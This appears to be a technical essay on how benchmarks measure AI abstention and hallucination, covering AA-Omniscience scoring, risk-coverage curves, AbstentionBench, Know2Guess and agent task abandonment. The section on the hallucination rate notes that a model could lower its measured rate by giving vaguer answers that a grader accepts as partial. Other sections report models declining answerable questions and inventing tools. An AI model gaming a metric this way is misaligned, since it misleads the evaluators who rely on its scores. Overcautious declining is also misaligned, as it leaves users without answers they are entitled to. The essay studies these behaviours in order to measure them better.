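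An automated agent wrote the questions from authoritative and recent sources, then filtered and revised them. Each question was meant to have one short, exact answer that only an expert could give. The agent repaired or dropped ambiguous drafts. For example, "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" became a question about a Privy Council case decided in 2020. The agent discarded a question about the last-modified date of the Python 3.13 documentation because it tested knowledge of a web page rather than of Python. Artificial Analysis also tried each question on models from many laboratories to make sure the set was hard enough. As with SimpleQA, this selection lowers scores towards zero or below.

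Models answer without search or other tools. The prompt tells them to answer only if they are confident and that abstaining is better than being wrong, but not how much better. Another model then grades each reply as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. For example, one question asks for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place, and the reference answer is 24.8. A reply of "25" is partially correct, and "28.0" is incorrect. If the model replies that it can't be certain without checking a table, the grade is not attempted.

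From these grades come two main figures besides accuracy. The Omniscience Index, which the current leaderboard calls the Net Score, is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. It is the three-way score at L = 1, with partial answers worth the same as abstentions. The hallucination rate is

wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + abstentions)

The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among all replies that were not right. It is 100% for Model A and 25% for Model B. Any two of accuracy, the Omniscience Index and the hallucination rate are enough to calculate the third, because the percentage of wrong answers equals accuracy minus the Omniscience Index.

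### Results from November 2025 to December 2026

At launch, only three of 36 models scored above zero on the Omniscience Index. Claude 4.1 Opus led with 4.8, followed by GPT-5.1 and Grok 4. A model that always abstained would have scored zero and come fourth. Grok 4 and GPT-5 at high effort had the highest accuracy, 39%, but GPT-5's hallucination rate of 81% put it about ten points below zero. Artificial Analysis reports that Claude 4.5 Haiku had the lowest hallucination rate, 26%, but an accuracy of only 16%. By these figures, it answered about 22% of the questions wrongly, more than it answered correctly, and scored roughly −6.

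Google's Gemini 3 Pro soon took the lead with 13 points, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*, which attributed the score mainly to its accuracy. VentureBeat reported 54% accuracy and a hallucination rate of 88%. The test was meant to discourage guessing, but Gemini 3 Pro led it while almost never declining to answer, because it gave enough correct answers to offset its wrong ones.

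By March 2026 the next version, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, was leading the Omniscience Index with 33 points, as Artificial Analysis reported, and The Decoder gives its hallucination rate as 50%. These figures imply an accuracy of about 55%, hardly more than its predecessor's, so nearly all of the 20-point gain came from withholding answers that would have been wrong. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then set an accuracy record of 57%, but its hallucination rate of 86% implies an Omniscience Index score of only about 20.

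A similar change occurred between two OpenAI models later in the year. At max effort, GPT-5.6 Sol had a hallucination rate of 92%. Artificial Analysis (2026) measured 51% for GPT-6 Astra, which was also four points more accurate. If GPT-6 Astra got around 60% of the questions right, its lower hallucination rate, which an accuracy table would not show, added about 16 points to the Omniscience Index, and its higher accuracy added about 8.

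The table follows the score of some leading models, with the percentage of wrong answers and the score at L = 3 worked out from the published figures:

| Model and date | Right | Wrong | Hallucination rate | Omniscience Index (L = 1) | Score at L = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.1 Opus, November 2025 | 36% | 31% | 48% | 4.8 | −58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | 54% | 41% | 88% | 13 | −69 |
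| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, March 2026 | about 55% | about 22% | 50% | 33 | about −12 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (max), September 2026 | 67% | 24% | about 73% | 43 | −5 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (max), December 2026, version 1.1 | 79% | 12% | about 57% | 67 | 43 |

The leading score rose from about 5 to 67 in just over a year, and the share of wrong answers fell from 31% to 12%. But the last leading model has a higher hallucination rate than the first. Much of the progress has come from models answering more questions correctly, which leaves fewer to get wrong. On the questions it doesn't answer correctly, Claude Fable 5.2 still gives a wrong answer more often than it abstains.

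The last row also comes from a different set of questions, the 3,000 in version 1.1, which Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced on October 27, 2026. The firm removed questions that had become too easy and 600 that it had published, added new ones, and corrected others that were ambiguous or wrong. Scores fell by two points on average, and the firm warns against comparing them directly with the old ones. It also released a new public sample. The *AA-Omniscience v1.1* page shows that 86 models score almost the same on the public and private questions, with a correlation of 0.991, which suggests that testers who want to try the method can reasonably use the public sample in place of the private questions.

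The grader has also changed, from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Preview for the first results to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna for the current ones. According to Artificial Analysis (2026), an August 2026 update to the grading of several tests, including AA-Omniscience, raised scores slightly. These changes don't come close to explaining a 60-point rise, but they could account for a small difference between two models tested months apart.

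Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) places OpenAI's newest model, GPT-6.2 Astra, second to Claude Fable 5.2 in accuracy, but the model answered the new questions, so its results can't be compared directly with GPT-6 Astra's from September. Even on the same questions, a model with a higher hallucination rate can make fewer errors. A model that gets 62% right with a hallucination rate of 50% gives 19 wrong answers per 100 questions, while one that gets 72% right with a rate of 60% gives about 17.

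### What the hallucination rate and the index reward

MiniCPM5-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, which is small by current standards, had the lowest hallucination rate on the September 2026 leaderboard. Artificial Analysis put its rate at 1%, and the next lowest was 12%. A rate of 1% requires giving almost no wrong answers to questions the model can't answer, and the easiest way to do that is to give almost no answers. A system that always abstained would have a perfect rate of 0%. If MiniCPM5-1B knew 5% of the material, it must have declined or only partly answered about 94 questions in every 100.

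Capable models can also have low rates. On the December leaderboard, Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort and Gemini 4 Argon at high effort have the lowest, at 4% each, and LFM3-1.7B, another very small model, is third at 8%. Readers cannot tell from the rate alone which of these models are useful for answering questions.

The hallucination rate can get worse even when a model makes a good decision. Suppose Model B answers 20 of the 30 questions it declined and gets 12 right and 8 wrong. At L = 1, its score rises from 50 to 54, but its hallucination rate also rises, from 25% to 64%, because it now has 18 wrong answers among the 28 questions it didn't get right. Partial answers distort the rate downward because they count in the denominator but not the numerator. A model could therefore lower its rate by replacing exact wrong figures with vaguer ones that a grader accepts as partly correct.

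The Omniscience Index avoids these problems, but it suits only users for whom a wrong answer does exactly as much harm as a right one does good. Claude Fable 5.1 at max effort had an accuracy of 67% and an Omniscience Index of 43, so 24% of its replies were wrong. If a wrong answer does three times as much harm as a right one does good (L = 3), the model scores 67 − 72 = −5, which is worse than the 0 it would get by declining every question. Rounding in the published figures can't change the sign. About 74% of its definite answers were right, and breaking even at L = 3 requires 75%. The model was within a point of the top of the September ranking, yet a user with L = 3 would have done better not to consult it on these hard questions.

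By December, Claude Fable 5.2 was well above zero, with 43 points at L = 3. Its score stays positive until L reaches about 6.6. At L = 9 it would score −29, so a user who needs 90% reliability on questions of this difficulty should still not rely on its answers without checking them. Artificial Analysis could publish these scores without new testing, because calculating them requires only the accuracy and the Omniscience Index.

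Small gaps in the ranking also deserve little weight. GPT-6 Astra at high effort led Claude Fable 5.1 by 44 to 43 in September. Repeated runs gave nearly identical scores, but a different set of 6,000 similar questions could easily move each score by a point, and a set of 3,000 could move it by more.

### Abstention inside the Intelligence Index

Artificial Analysis ranks models mainly by its Intelligence Index, a weighted average of nine tests covering office work, coding, science and general knowledge. According to VentureBeat, version 4 gave AA-Omniscience accuracy and hallucination rate a weight of 6.25% each. Version 5, released with AA-Omniscience v1.1, gives accuracy a weight of 10% and "non-hallucination" (1 minus the hallucination rate) a weight of 5%. The index does not include the right-minus-wrong score.

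Including abstention in a capability ranking penalizes errors in a score that developers and buyers look at. The effect is large enough to notice. With the version 5 weights, cutting the hallucination rate from 92% to 51% adds about two points, and when that version came out, Artificial Analysis ranked Claude Opus 5.5 ahead of GPT-6 Astra by 58 to 57. This partly achieves the change to popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues wanted.

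But the total doesn't show where the points came from. A model that guesses at everything loses at most five points, and it can make them up by writing better code. A system that declines every knowledge question gets all five points for non-hallucination, while Model A, with 60% accuracy and no abstentions, gets six in total from the two components. Artificial Analysis publishes the components separately, so only people who read just the headline figure, probably the majority, miss this information.

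Combining accuracy with the hallucination rate can also lower a model's score when it answers more questions correctly. Claude Fable 5.2 got about 79% of the questions right and 12% wrong. Its accuracy earns 7.9 points and its hallucination rate of 12/21 earns another 2.14, for a total of 10.04. Suppose it had correctly answered another 1% of the questions instead of declining them. Its accuracy would rise to 80%, but its hallucination rate would also rise, to 12/20, because the same number of errors would be a larger share of the questions it didn't answer correctly. The total would fall slightly, to 8.0 + 2.0 = 10.00.

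In general, if n is the share of questions that a model does not get right and h is its hallucination rate, answering one more question raises its version 5 total only if

p > 1/(2n + 1 − h)

For Model B the threshold is about 65%. For Claude Fable 5.2 it is above 100%, so the model would not gain by answering a question it now declines, however confident it was. The new weights make this less likely than the equal weights of version 4 did, but it can still happen. The amounts are far too small to affect anyone's choice of model, but a designer who wants models to follow a fixed threshold should calculate the total from right and wrong answers as shares of all questions. With a plain penalty, an extra right answer can never lower the score.

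### Risk–coverage curves

Every score so far treats a model's decision to answer or decline as final. If the tester also has a confidence value for each answer, they can work out how the model would have done if it had declined more often. The tester has the model answer everything, sorts the answers from most to least confident, and calculates the error rate among the top 25%, the top 50% and so on. Plotting these error rates against coverage gives a risk–coverage curve. The error rate of Geifman and El-Yaniv's image classifier at 79% coverage is one point on such a curve.

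Suppose each of Model A's 100 answers comes with a confidence value, and we sort the answers from highest to lowest confidence. If we split them into four groups of 25, the groups contain 24, 19, 12 and 5 right answers, in that order.

| Coverage | Right | Wrong | Error rate | Score at L = 1 | Score at L = 3 | Score at L = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 24 | 1 | 4% | 23 | 21 | 15 |
| 50% | 43 | 7 | 14% | 36 | 22 | −20 |
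| 75% | 55 | 20 | 27% | 35 | −5 | −125 |
| 100% | 60 | 40 | 40% | 20 | −60 | −300 |

Model A scored very poorly at L = 9 when it answered everything, but it can score 15 if it gives only its 25 most confident answers. The threshold rule gives the best cut-off. The next 25 answers are 76% right, so they are worth giving at L = 3, where the threshold is 75%, but not at L = 9, where it is 90%. The curve also allows a fairer comparison with Model B, which had a 14% error rate at 70% coverage. Model A has to cut its coverage to 50% to match that error rate, so its guessing explains only part of Model B's advantage.

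Some researchers summarize the curve by the area under it, which is the average error rate across all levels of coverage. For the four rows above, the average is about 21%. If the confidence values were random, the error rate would be about 40% at every level. A perfect ordering, with all 60 right answers first, would bring the average down to 15%. The average depends on knowledge as well as judgement, since a model with 90 right answers would do better even with a random ordering. Comparing each model with its own best and worst possible orderings removes some of that dependence.

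A curve is better than a single score when somebody other than the model will set the cut-off. A hospital might let a system answer the questions on which its confidence is highest and send the rest to a doctor. The hospital then needs to know how many questions the doctor would receive at an acceptable error rate, and how often the model guesses by default hardly matters. A curve also suits a benchmark whose users weigh wrong and withheld answers very differently, because each user can choose a different cut-off.

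The plain score is the better measure for ordinary chatbot users because it evaluates the model's behaviour as they will encounter it. It also ranks models, which curves often cannot do because one model may make fewer errors at low coverage and another at high coverage. Ravikumar adds that scores at a fixed threshold are comparable between models that answer different shares of the questions, whereas curves should be compared at the same coverage.

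A curve is hard to draw mainly because few published results include confidence for each question, which is why Ravikumar's SimpleQA results are a table instead. New benchmarks would have to collect these values from the start, but this takes little extra work. Artificial Analysis notes that the prompt for HLE-Diamond, the 1,000-question revision of Humanity's Last Exam, already includes a request for a confidence score with every answer.

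A curve depends only on the order of the confidence values. A model that reports 99%, 98% and 97% for three answers produces the same curve as one that reports 90%, 60% and 30%, if the same answers are right. The hospital therefore has to find the right cut-off from results on questions whose answers it already knows, rather than telling the system to answer whenever its reported confidence is at least 90%.

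## Choosing questions a system should decline

The questions in a test determine whether its score measures abstention. Some questions can't be answered by anyone. For example, if a vet prescribes 5 mg of a drug per kilogram of body weight, nobody can work out a dog's dose without its weight. Other questions, such as those about obscure facts in AA-Omniscience, have an answer that a particular system can't give. A tester can label the dosage question "decline" in advance for every model, but has to label an obscure question using each model's own results, because one model may answer it correctly and another may not.

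*KGHaluBench* (2026) tests models' knowledge of entities in a knowledge graph. Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B each described 38.8% of the entities correctly, but Llama hallucinated on 30% and Gemma on 59%, because Llama declined more often. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5-Mini each declined about half of the questions. That could be good judgement or excessive caution, depending on how often they would have been right had they answered.

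To find out which questions are beyond a model's knowledge, a tester can ask the model each question many times and tell it to answer every time. Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) did something similar in *TIAR* to prepare training data for one of the methods they compared. They sampled 256 answers per question and treated a question as beyond the model's knowledge only if every answer was wrong. This rule is too strict for a test. A model that gets a question right 1% of the time has only about an 8% chance of failing all 256 times, so the question would usually count as known. On a four-option question, even blind guessing would almost always produce at least one correct answer.

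A better method is to estimate the probability of a right answer and compare it with the answering threshold. If a model gets a question right in 6 of 20 attempts, it should decline at L = 1, where the threshold is 50%, but answer at L = 1/3, where it is 25%. Twenty attempts give only a rough estimate. If the true probability is 50%, the model will get from 6 to 14 attempts right about 96% of the time. Testers should therefore run more attempts on questions near the threshold or leave those questions out.

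### Questions nobody could answer

Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*, assembled more than 35,000 questions from 20 data sets. They searched the research literature, drew up a shortlist of 82 data sets and kept 17. They made the other three from well-known mathematics and science tests by keeping each original question and adding a copy without the text that came before the final sentence. They group the data sets into six scenarios:

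| Scenario | Why the system should abstain | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Answer unknown | Nobody has established the answer | An unsolved problem or a future event |
| False premise | The question assumes something untrue | How fast leopards with wings fly |
| Stale | The answer changed after the model's training | A recent change of officeholder |
| Subjective | The answer depends on personal views | A controversial moral choice |
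| Underspecified context | The background lacks a necessary fact | A dose per kilogram with no weight |
| Underspecified intent | The question itself is unclear | "Who is the prime minister?" with no country |

Every question has a label for whether the system should abstain. Recall is the share of questions labeled "abstain" on which the system abstains, and precision is the share of its abstentions that are on those questions. Suppose a model is given 100 unanswerable and 100 answerable questions and declines 70 of the unanswerable ones and 10 of the answerable ones. Its recall is 70% and its precision is 70/80, or 88%. The benchmark also reports F1, which combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) and is 78% here.

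The labels use a broad definition of abstention, which includes correcting a false premise, asking for clarification and setting out several points of view. A small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, classifies each reply as an abstention or not.

None of the 20 models did well on every set of questions. Recall was nearly perfect on one set of questions with unknown answers and close to zero on medical questions that lacked the patient's details. Size made almost no difference. For example, the 405-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 abstained about as well as the 8-billion-parameter version. A system prompt that described when to abstain improved recall without much loss of precision.

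### Whether reasoning training weakens abstention

AbstentionBench found a 24% average fall in abstention by comparing DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B with Llama 3.3 70B, and s1.1 32B with Qwen 2.5 32B. In each pair, developers made the first model by training the second for reasoning, so the comparison is fair, though limited.

In 2026, *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* reported a wider test, which compared reasoning and ordinary versions of six open models with about 4 to 32 billion parameters. It used 500 questions from AbstentionBench and 500 from QuestBench, where the unanswerable items are school mathematics problems with one variable removed. The reasoning models had a larger gap between accuracy on answerable questions and correct abstention on unanswerable ones. This supports the earlier finding, though the gap can also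 widen because a model answers more questions correctly.

The failure is at least partly a matter of behaviour rather than ability. On a set of 744 questions, *AbstentionOPSD* found that Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B handled only 47% and 48% of the unanswerable ones correctly. Adding a two-sentence prompt that told them to answer if they could and otherwise abstain raised this to 75% and 79%, while unnecessary abstentions stayed below 1%. Without the prompt, Qwen3-4B made up an answer in more than two-fifths of the cases where its reasoning mentioned a missing premise.

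Pan and colleagues also tested three leading models of late 2025 on one data set from each AbstentionBench scenario. The table gives their recall:

| Scenario | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer unknown | 100% | 96% | 83% |
| Underspecified intent | 100% | 84% | 96% |
| Subjective | 86% | 93% | 100% |
| Underspecified context | 62% | 68% | 62% |
| False premise | 56% | 59% | 67% |
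| Stale | 73% | 36% | 20% |

All three models still failed to decline about a third or more of the questions with missing facts, and of those with false premises. Smaller differences mean little because the samples were small. For example, the "subjective" scores of 86%, 93% and 100% are what a model would get for declining 12, 13 or 14 of 14 questions.

The low scores on stale questions may come from outdated labels. AbstentionBench marks a question as unanswerable if its answer changed between October and December 2024, on the assumption that the model finished training before the change. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 came out about a year later and had probably learned many of the new answers. Unless Pan and colleagues updated the labels, a correct answer could count as a failure to abstain and lower a model's recall.

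Pan and colleagues did not compare these models with versions that lacked reasoning training. The evidence that abstention falls after such training therefore comes from open models, most of them small, and it's unclear how much of it applies to the leading models of December 2026.

Agents can fail in a similar way when they need a tool that they don't have. In *The Reasoning Trap*, Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025) built SimpleToolHalluBench, which has two requests for each of 296 tools. In one setting, the user tells the model to use a specific tool, but the model has no tools. In the other, the user describes a task without naming a tool, and the model has only an irrelevant one, such as a calculator for a question about the weather. A model counts as hallucinating if it invents a tool or misuses the irrelevant one.

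| Model | No tool, without → with reasoning | Irrelevant tool, without → with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 35% → 74% | 55% → 79% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63% → 96% | 99.7% → 100% |
| Qwen3-8B | 4.1% → 5.4% | 36% → 57% |
| Qwen3-32B | 5.1% → 8.8% | 47% → 51% |

For the first two models, "with reasoning" means a version trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model. For the Qwen3 models, it means switching on a thinking mode. The rate rose in all eight comparisons, but not always by much. The increase from 4.1% to 5.4%, for example, was four requests out of 296.

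Yin and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B to use tools, either with or without a step of written reasoning before each action. Hallucinations in the no-tool setting rose from 35% to 41% without the reasoning step and to 90% with it. This suggests that reasoning was the cause, although the model trained with reasoning also learned the training task much better. Telling that model not to use tools it hadn't been given lowered its rate only to 87.5%. Further training on examples of honest replies lowered it to 56%, but also made the model worse at using the tools it did have.

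Every request in SimpleToolHalluBench requires a tool that is missing, so a system that never called any tool would get a perfect score. The test needs a matching set in which the right tool is present. Comparing the benchmark's two settings directly also wouldn't measure the effect of an irrelevant tool, because only one setting names the missing tool in the request.

### Giving the model a way to decline

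Whether a model can abstain on a multiple-choice test depends on the options. In *Knowing When to Abstain*, Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026) presented each medical exam question in four versions: as written, with an option to abstain added, with key facts removed, and with both changes. GPT-4.1-mini chose which facts to remove.

The study measured uncertainty with conformal prediction, which uses the model's probabilities to build a set of plausible options for each question. The cut-off for including an option is chosen so that the set contains the right answer at least 90% of the time. A set of one option means the model is confident, and a set of four means it can hardly narrow the choice.

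Adding the option to abstain increased uncertainty and abstention far more than removing key facts did. Larger models, worked examples and step-by-step reasoning made little difference. GPT-4.1 was among the exceptions, as its uncertainty didn't always rise when it had the option.

The finding is useful for test designers, but the comparison favours the abstain option. A model can't choose to abstain without that option, however many facts are missing, and an extra option may by itself enlarge the set of plausible answers. A more informative test would keep the option in both versions and compare how often the model abstains with and without the key facts. If a model declined 30% of the complete questions and 35% of the incomplete ones, most of its abstentions would be due to the option rather than the missing facts.

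### Unanswerable questions that look different

*Know2Guess* (Meng, Zhang et al., 2026) combines 960 answerable questions from existing tests with 240 unanswerable ones generated from templates. Some of the unanswerable questions ask about invented people, works or records, such as the artist behind a mural in a town that doesn't exist. Others link plausible-sounding elements in a way that no source supports. The rest leave out a necessary detail, for example by asking which of two identical folders a visitor moved. Models must label each reply as an answer, an abstention or a policy refusal, so a refusal on safety grounds earns no credit for abstention. This distinction mattered for Qwen2.5-1.5B, which gave policy refusals to 67% of these mostly harmless questions.

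These are the results for four of the nine models:

| Model | Answerable: right | Answerable: declined | Unanswerable: declined | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 48% | 6% | 92% | 57% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 24B | 44% | 4% | 94% | 54% |
| Qwen3-8B | 34% | 36% | 100% | 47% |
| Llama 3 8B | 41% | 0.1% | 11% | 35% |

Qwen3-8B declined every unanswerable question, but it also declined more than a third of the answerable ones. A test with only unanswerable questions would have missed this and given it a perfect score. Llama 3 8B declined only 11% of the unanswerable questions, in large part because of the prompt. A shorter prompt raised that figure to 73%, while accuracy on the answerable questions fell by only four points.

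High abstention on these questions may not show that a model recognizes what it doesn't know. Meng and colleagues trained a simple classifier on 120 of the questions, using only words and short strings of letters. When given one answerable and one unanswerable question from the rest of the test, it picked out the unanswerable one 98% of the time. Words such as "observatory", "composer" and "festival" were signs of an unanswerable question. A language model could use the same clues, and a developer could easily teach it to by training it on similar questions. Meng and colleagues treat the result as a warning about the validity of their test.

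### How many questions should be unanswerable

The overall score in Know2Guess is the share of questions handled correctly, either by a right answer or by a warranted abstention. About 20% of the questions are unanswerable, so a system that declined everything would score about 20%, higher than three of the nine models. With a larger share of unanswerable questions, it would do much better. The table applies the published rates for two of the models to tests with different mixes:

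| Share unanswerable | Qwen3.5-9B | Qwen3-8B | Always abstain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 57% | 47% | 20% |
| 50% | 70% | 67% | 50% |
| 80% | 84% | 87% | 80% |

Qwen3-8B overtakes Qwen3.5-9B once about 65% of the questions are unanswerable, even though neither model's behaviour has changed. A designer could therefore decide which model ranks higher by choosing the proportion of unanswerable questions.

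A system that declines every question can still get a high F1. Its recall is 100%, and its precision equals the share of unanswerable questions. If half the questions are unanswerable, its F1 is 67%, the same as Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored on false premises in the tests by Pan and colleagues. If 80% are unanswerable, its F1 is 89%.

Precision can also make a model look much better than it would in use. Suppose a model declines 90% of unanswerable questions and 5% of answerable ones. In a test with 500 of each, it makes 450 warranted abstentions and 25 unnecessary ones, for a precision of 95%. If only 20 of every 1,000 questions from real users are unanswerable, it makes 18 warranted abstentions and 49 unnecessary ones, and its precision is 27%. A report should give the abstention rates on answerable and unanswerable questions separately, so that readers can calculate precision for any mix of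 the two.

### Building and checking the questions

A good way to write an unanswerable question is to start with an answerable one and remove a single fact. *AbstentionOPSD* uses a problem about a 36-minute payphone call whose price falls to 20 cents a minute after the sixteenth minute. The call costs $8 if the initial rate is 25 cents a minute, but nobody can work out the cost if the problem leaves out that rate. The topic and nearly all the words stay the same, so a model can't tell the two versions apart by subject or style.

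The tester should then give each pair one point only if the model answers the complete version correctly and declines the incomplete one. A model that always answers or always declines scores zero. A model that could solve every complete problem but declined at random half the time would score about 25%.

Even when each unanswerable question is paired with an answerable version, the wording can give away which is which. Removing all the background, as Kirichenko and colleagues did for their mathematics and science questions, makes the text noticeably short. Removing one variable, as in QuestBench, is less obvious. Testers can also delete an irrelevant sentence from some of the answerable versions so that length isn't a clue. They should then check that a simple word-based classifier, like the one used on Know2Guess, does little better than chance at telling the versions apart.

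#### Checking the labels

Removing a fact doesn't always make a question unanswerable. Kirichenko and colleagues rejected a version of Natural Questions, a set of web searches, because many of its supposedly unanswerable questions could be answered without the missing context. For a mathematics problem, a quick check is to fill the gap with two plausible values. If both give the same answer, the removed fact wasn't needed.

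For other questions, independent reviewers should try to answer each version and write down what is missing. Yin and colleagues had two people review every request and a third settle disagreements. Meng and colleagues also searched public sources for answers to their invented questions. One untrained reviewer isn't enough. In *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, 83 participants identified answerable mathematics problems more reliably than unanswerable ones.

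The answerable questions need the same care, because a faulty one can cause a test to penalize correct abstention. The MMLU audit found an average error rate of 6.49%, but Ravikumar notes that the rate was 57% among the virology questions. Suppose a tester combines 500 supposedly answerable questions, with the average error rate, and 500 unanswerable ones. About 32 of the supposedly answerable questions will be faulty. If all the faults make the question ambiguous or impossible, a model with perfect judgement will decline those 32, and the test will record an unnecessary abstention rate of 6.5% and a precision of 94%.

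Some of the faults will be wrong answer keys rather than ambiguous questions, and wrong keys lower the scores of models that answer correctly. But even a few ambiguous questions matter, because the rates of declining being measured are so low. The two Qwen3 models in *AbstentionOPSD* declined fewer than 1% of answerable questions. With 6% of the labels wrong, a tester could mistake a model that notices bad questions for one that is too cautious.

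#### Keeping some questions private

AbstentionBench uses only public data, so its scores may rise as developers train on similar questions. The training data for the Tülu models already includes part of CoCoNot, one of the benchmark's 20 data sets. Meng and colleagues recommend a public set for development and a hidden one that testers refresh from recent sources and publish after a delay. Both members of a pair, and any other questions made from the same template, should be in the same set. Otherwise a developer can learn from the public version which fact is missing from the private one.

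#### Testing the grader

If models reply in their own words, the tester also needs to know how often the grader mistakes an answer for an abstention or the reverse. Kirichenko and colleagues labelled 300 replies by hand, used half to develop their grader and tested it on the rest. It was right 88% of the time, with 86% precision and 83% recall. GPT-4o was about as accurate, but with 96% precision and 77% recall, it missed more abstentions and rarely mistook an answer for one.

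These figures imply that the chosen grader missed 17% of abstentions and wrongly counted about 9% of other replies as abstentions. At those rates, a model that declined 90% of unanswerable questions would have a measured recall of about 76%, and one that declined 80% would have about 68%, so a real difference of ten points would shrink to about seven. The effect varies by data set, since some models still scored 100% on the easiest ones.

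The grader's instructions also included the correct label for each question, with a warning that it might be unreliable. This could bias the grader towards counting a vague reply as an abstention when the question is labelled as one the model should decline. A safer design withholds the label and tests the grader on hedged replies from every model in the comparison. Testers should also publish each judgement. According to Stanford AIMS Lab's *AbstentionBench* page, the released scores are totals without a label for each reply, so nobody can use them to check how the grader treated a particular model.

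### Tasks an agent should abandon

Whether an agent can do a task depends on its tools and files as well as on the request. For example, an agent can find today's exchange rate only if it has internet access. *EARS* (2026), which studies abstention in multi-agent systems, points out that existing benchmarks typically define what is answerable for one fixed context. A tester who labels an agent task as possible or impossible should therefore consider the whole environment, and check the label again whenever the tools or files change.

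AA-Briefcase, the office-work test in Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, lets agents explicitly give up on a task. According to Artificial Analysis's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the test has 91 tasks from four simulated business projects with thousands of source files. An agent has up to 500 turns and no internet access. It ends a task by either submitting its files or calling a tool named `abandon_task_finish` with a brief reason. The instructions allow agents to use this tool if necessary inputs are missing, something the task depends on is unavailable, or the request makes no sense, but not "to escape difficulty."

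AA-Briefcase gives systems a tool for abandoning tasks but doesn't test whether they use it at the right times. Artificial Analysis grades the submitted files on whether they meet set criteria, on the quality of the analysis and on presentation. It doesn't list a separate score for abandoning the right tasks.

Such a score would need versions of the same task that differ in whether the agent can finish it. For a quarterly sales report, the easy version might have the March figures in a spreadsheet. In the hard version, they appear only in a scanned attachment to an old email. In the impossible version, they are nowhere in the files. An agent should finish the first two and abandon only the third. The hard version is needed to tell whether an agent that abandons the third has established that the figures are missing or just gave up looking.

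Making the third version is harder than deleting a sentence from a mathematics problem. Among thousands of files, the March total might survive in a slide or a chat message, or an agent might calculate it from the quarterly total and the other months' totals. Someone who knows the project would have to search for other ways to get the total, and the tester should inspect any run where an agent claims to have completed the impossible version.

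The tester also has to decide which gaps an agent may fill for itself. AA-Briefcase tells agents to record any clarifying assumptions in their final summary, which is reasonable when a chart title is missing but not when a month of sales figures is missing. The grader should also check the agent's stated reason, because an agent can be right to decline but give the wrong reason. For example, it might abandon a report because it can't open a spreadsheet, when the real problem is that the March figures are missing.

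Evaluators should report results for the easy, hard and impossible versions separately. Suppose an agent attempts 20 tasks in each version and abandons none of the easy ones, 8 of the hard ones and 18 of the impossible ones. Its recall is 90%, and it wrongly abandons 20% of the tasks it could have finished. That 20% is an average of 0% for the easy tasks and 40% for the hard ones, a difference readers can see only if the results are separate.

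## Stating the cost of an error and checking that the system responds

To test whether a model declines more questions when errors carry a larger penalty, an evaluator has to state the scoring rule in the question. Kalai and colleagues call this an open rubric.

### What the rule tells the model

An evaluator can state the scoring rule in a sentence or two after the question. For L = 3, the evaluator might tell the model that a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 3 and "I don't know" earns nothing, so it should answer only if it is more than 75% sure. Kalai and colleagues mostly used another version, in which they told the model to abstain if its chance of being right was below 75% and said that abstaining would earn 75% of the credit for a right answer.

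Both versions set the same threshold, because rewards of 1, 0.75 and 0 rescale to 1, 0 and −3. Kalai and colleagues find the reward for abstaining simpler to understand, and a small trial with penalties gave similar results. When L = 0, under their rule, the model should never abstain and should guess if unsure.

If the penalty is hidden, the model has to guess it. Suppose it is 60% sure of an answer. It can expect to gain 0.2 points by answering if L = 1, but to lose 0.6 if L = 3. If the hidden penalty is 1, a model that assumes 3 will abstain and score lower on average, even if its estimate of 60% is exactly right. The harm an error does also varies with the situation. In the examples Kalai and colleagues give, inventing the meaning of an acronym does less harm than inventing the capacity of a lift. OpenAI's published guidelines for its models rank a right answer above no answer and no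 answer above a wrong one, without specifying how much better each is than the next. The AA-Omniscience prompt doesn't specify this either.

### Four leading models on SimpleQA

In February 2026 Kalai and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 all 4,326 SimpleQA questions, with and without a stated rule. They repeated the test with the mitigation mentioned earlier, in which a model abstains if two of its answers disagree. The table gives average points per question, with the mitigated score after the arrow. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026), a later study of smaller models, reprinted the figures in the last two columns, which are for the models without the mitigation.

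| Model | No rule, L = 0 | Stated rule, L = 1 | Stated rule, L = 3 | Stated rule, L = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.46 → 0.55 | −0.05 | −1.50 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.18 → 0.30 | −0.31 | −1.34 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.22 → 0.26 | −0.17 | −1.19 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.14 → 0.17 | −0.20 | −1.01 |
| Always abstain | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The mitigation cut GPT-5's wrong answers from 44% to 14%, although it looks harmful when judged by accuracy alone. When the rule was stated, the mitigation raised every score, including those at L = 0. The L = 0 scores are weak evidence about abstention, however, because the rule forbids abstaining there and the models instead picked the better of their two answers.

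The penalty by itself explains much of the reversal. If the answers that GPT-5 gave without seeing any rule are scored at L = 1, the mitigation still raises its score from 0.05 to 0.28. The effect of stating the rule is clearer in the models without the mitigation. At L = 1, stating it raised GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22, but Gemini 3 Pro's by only 0.03.

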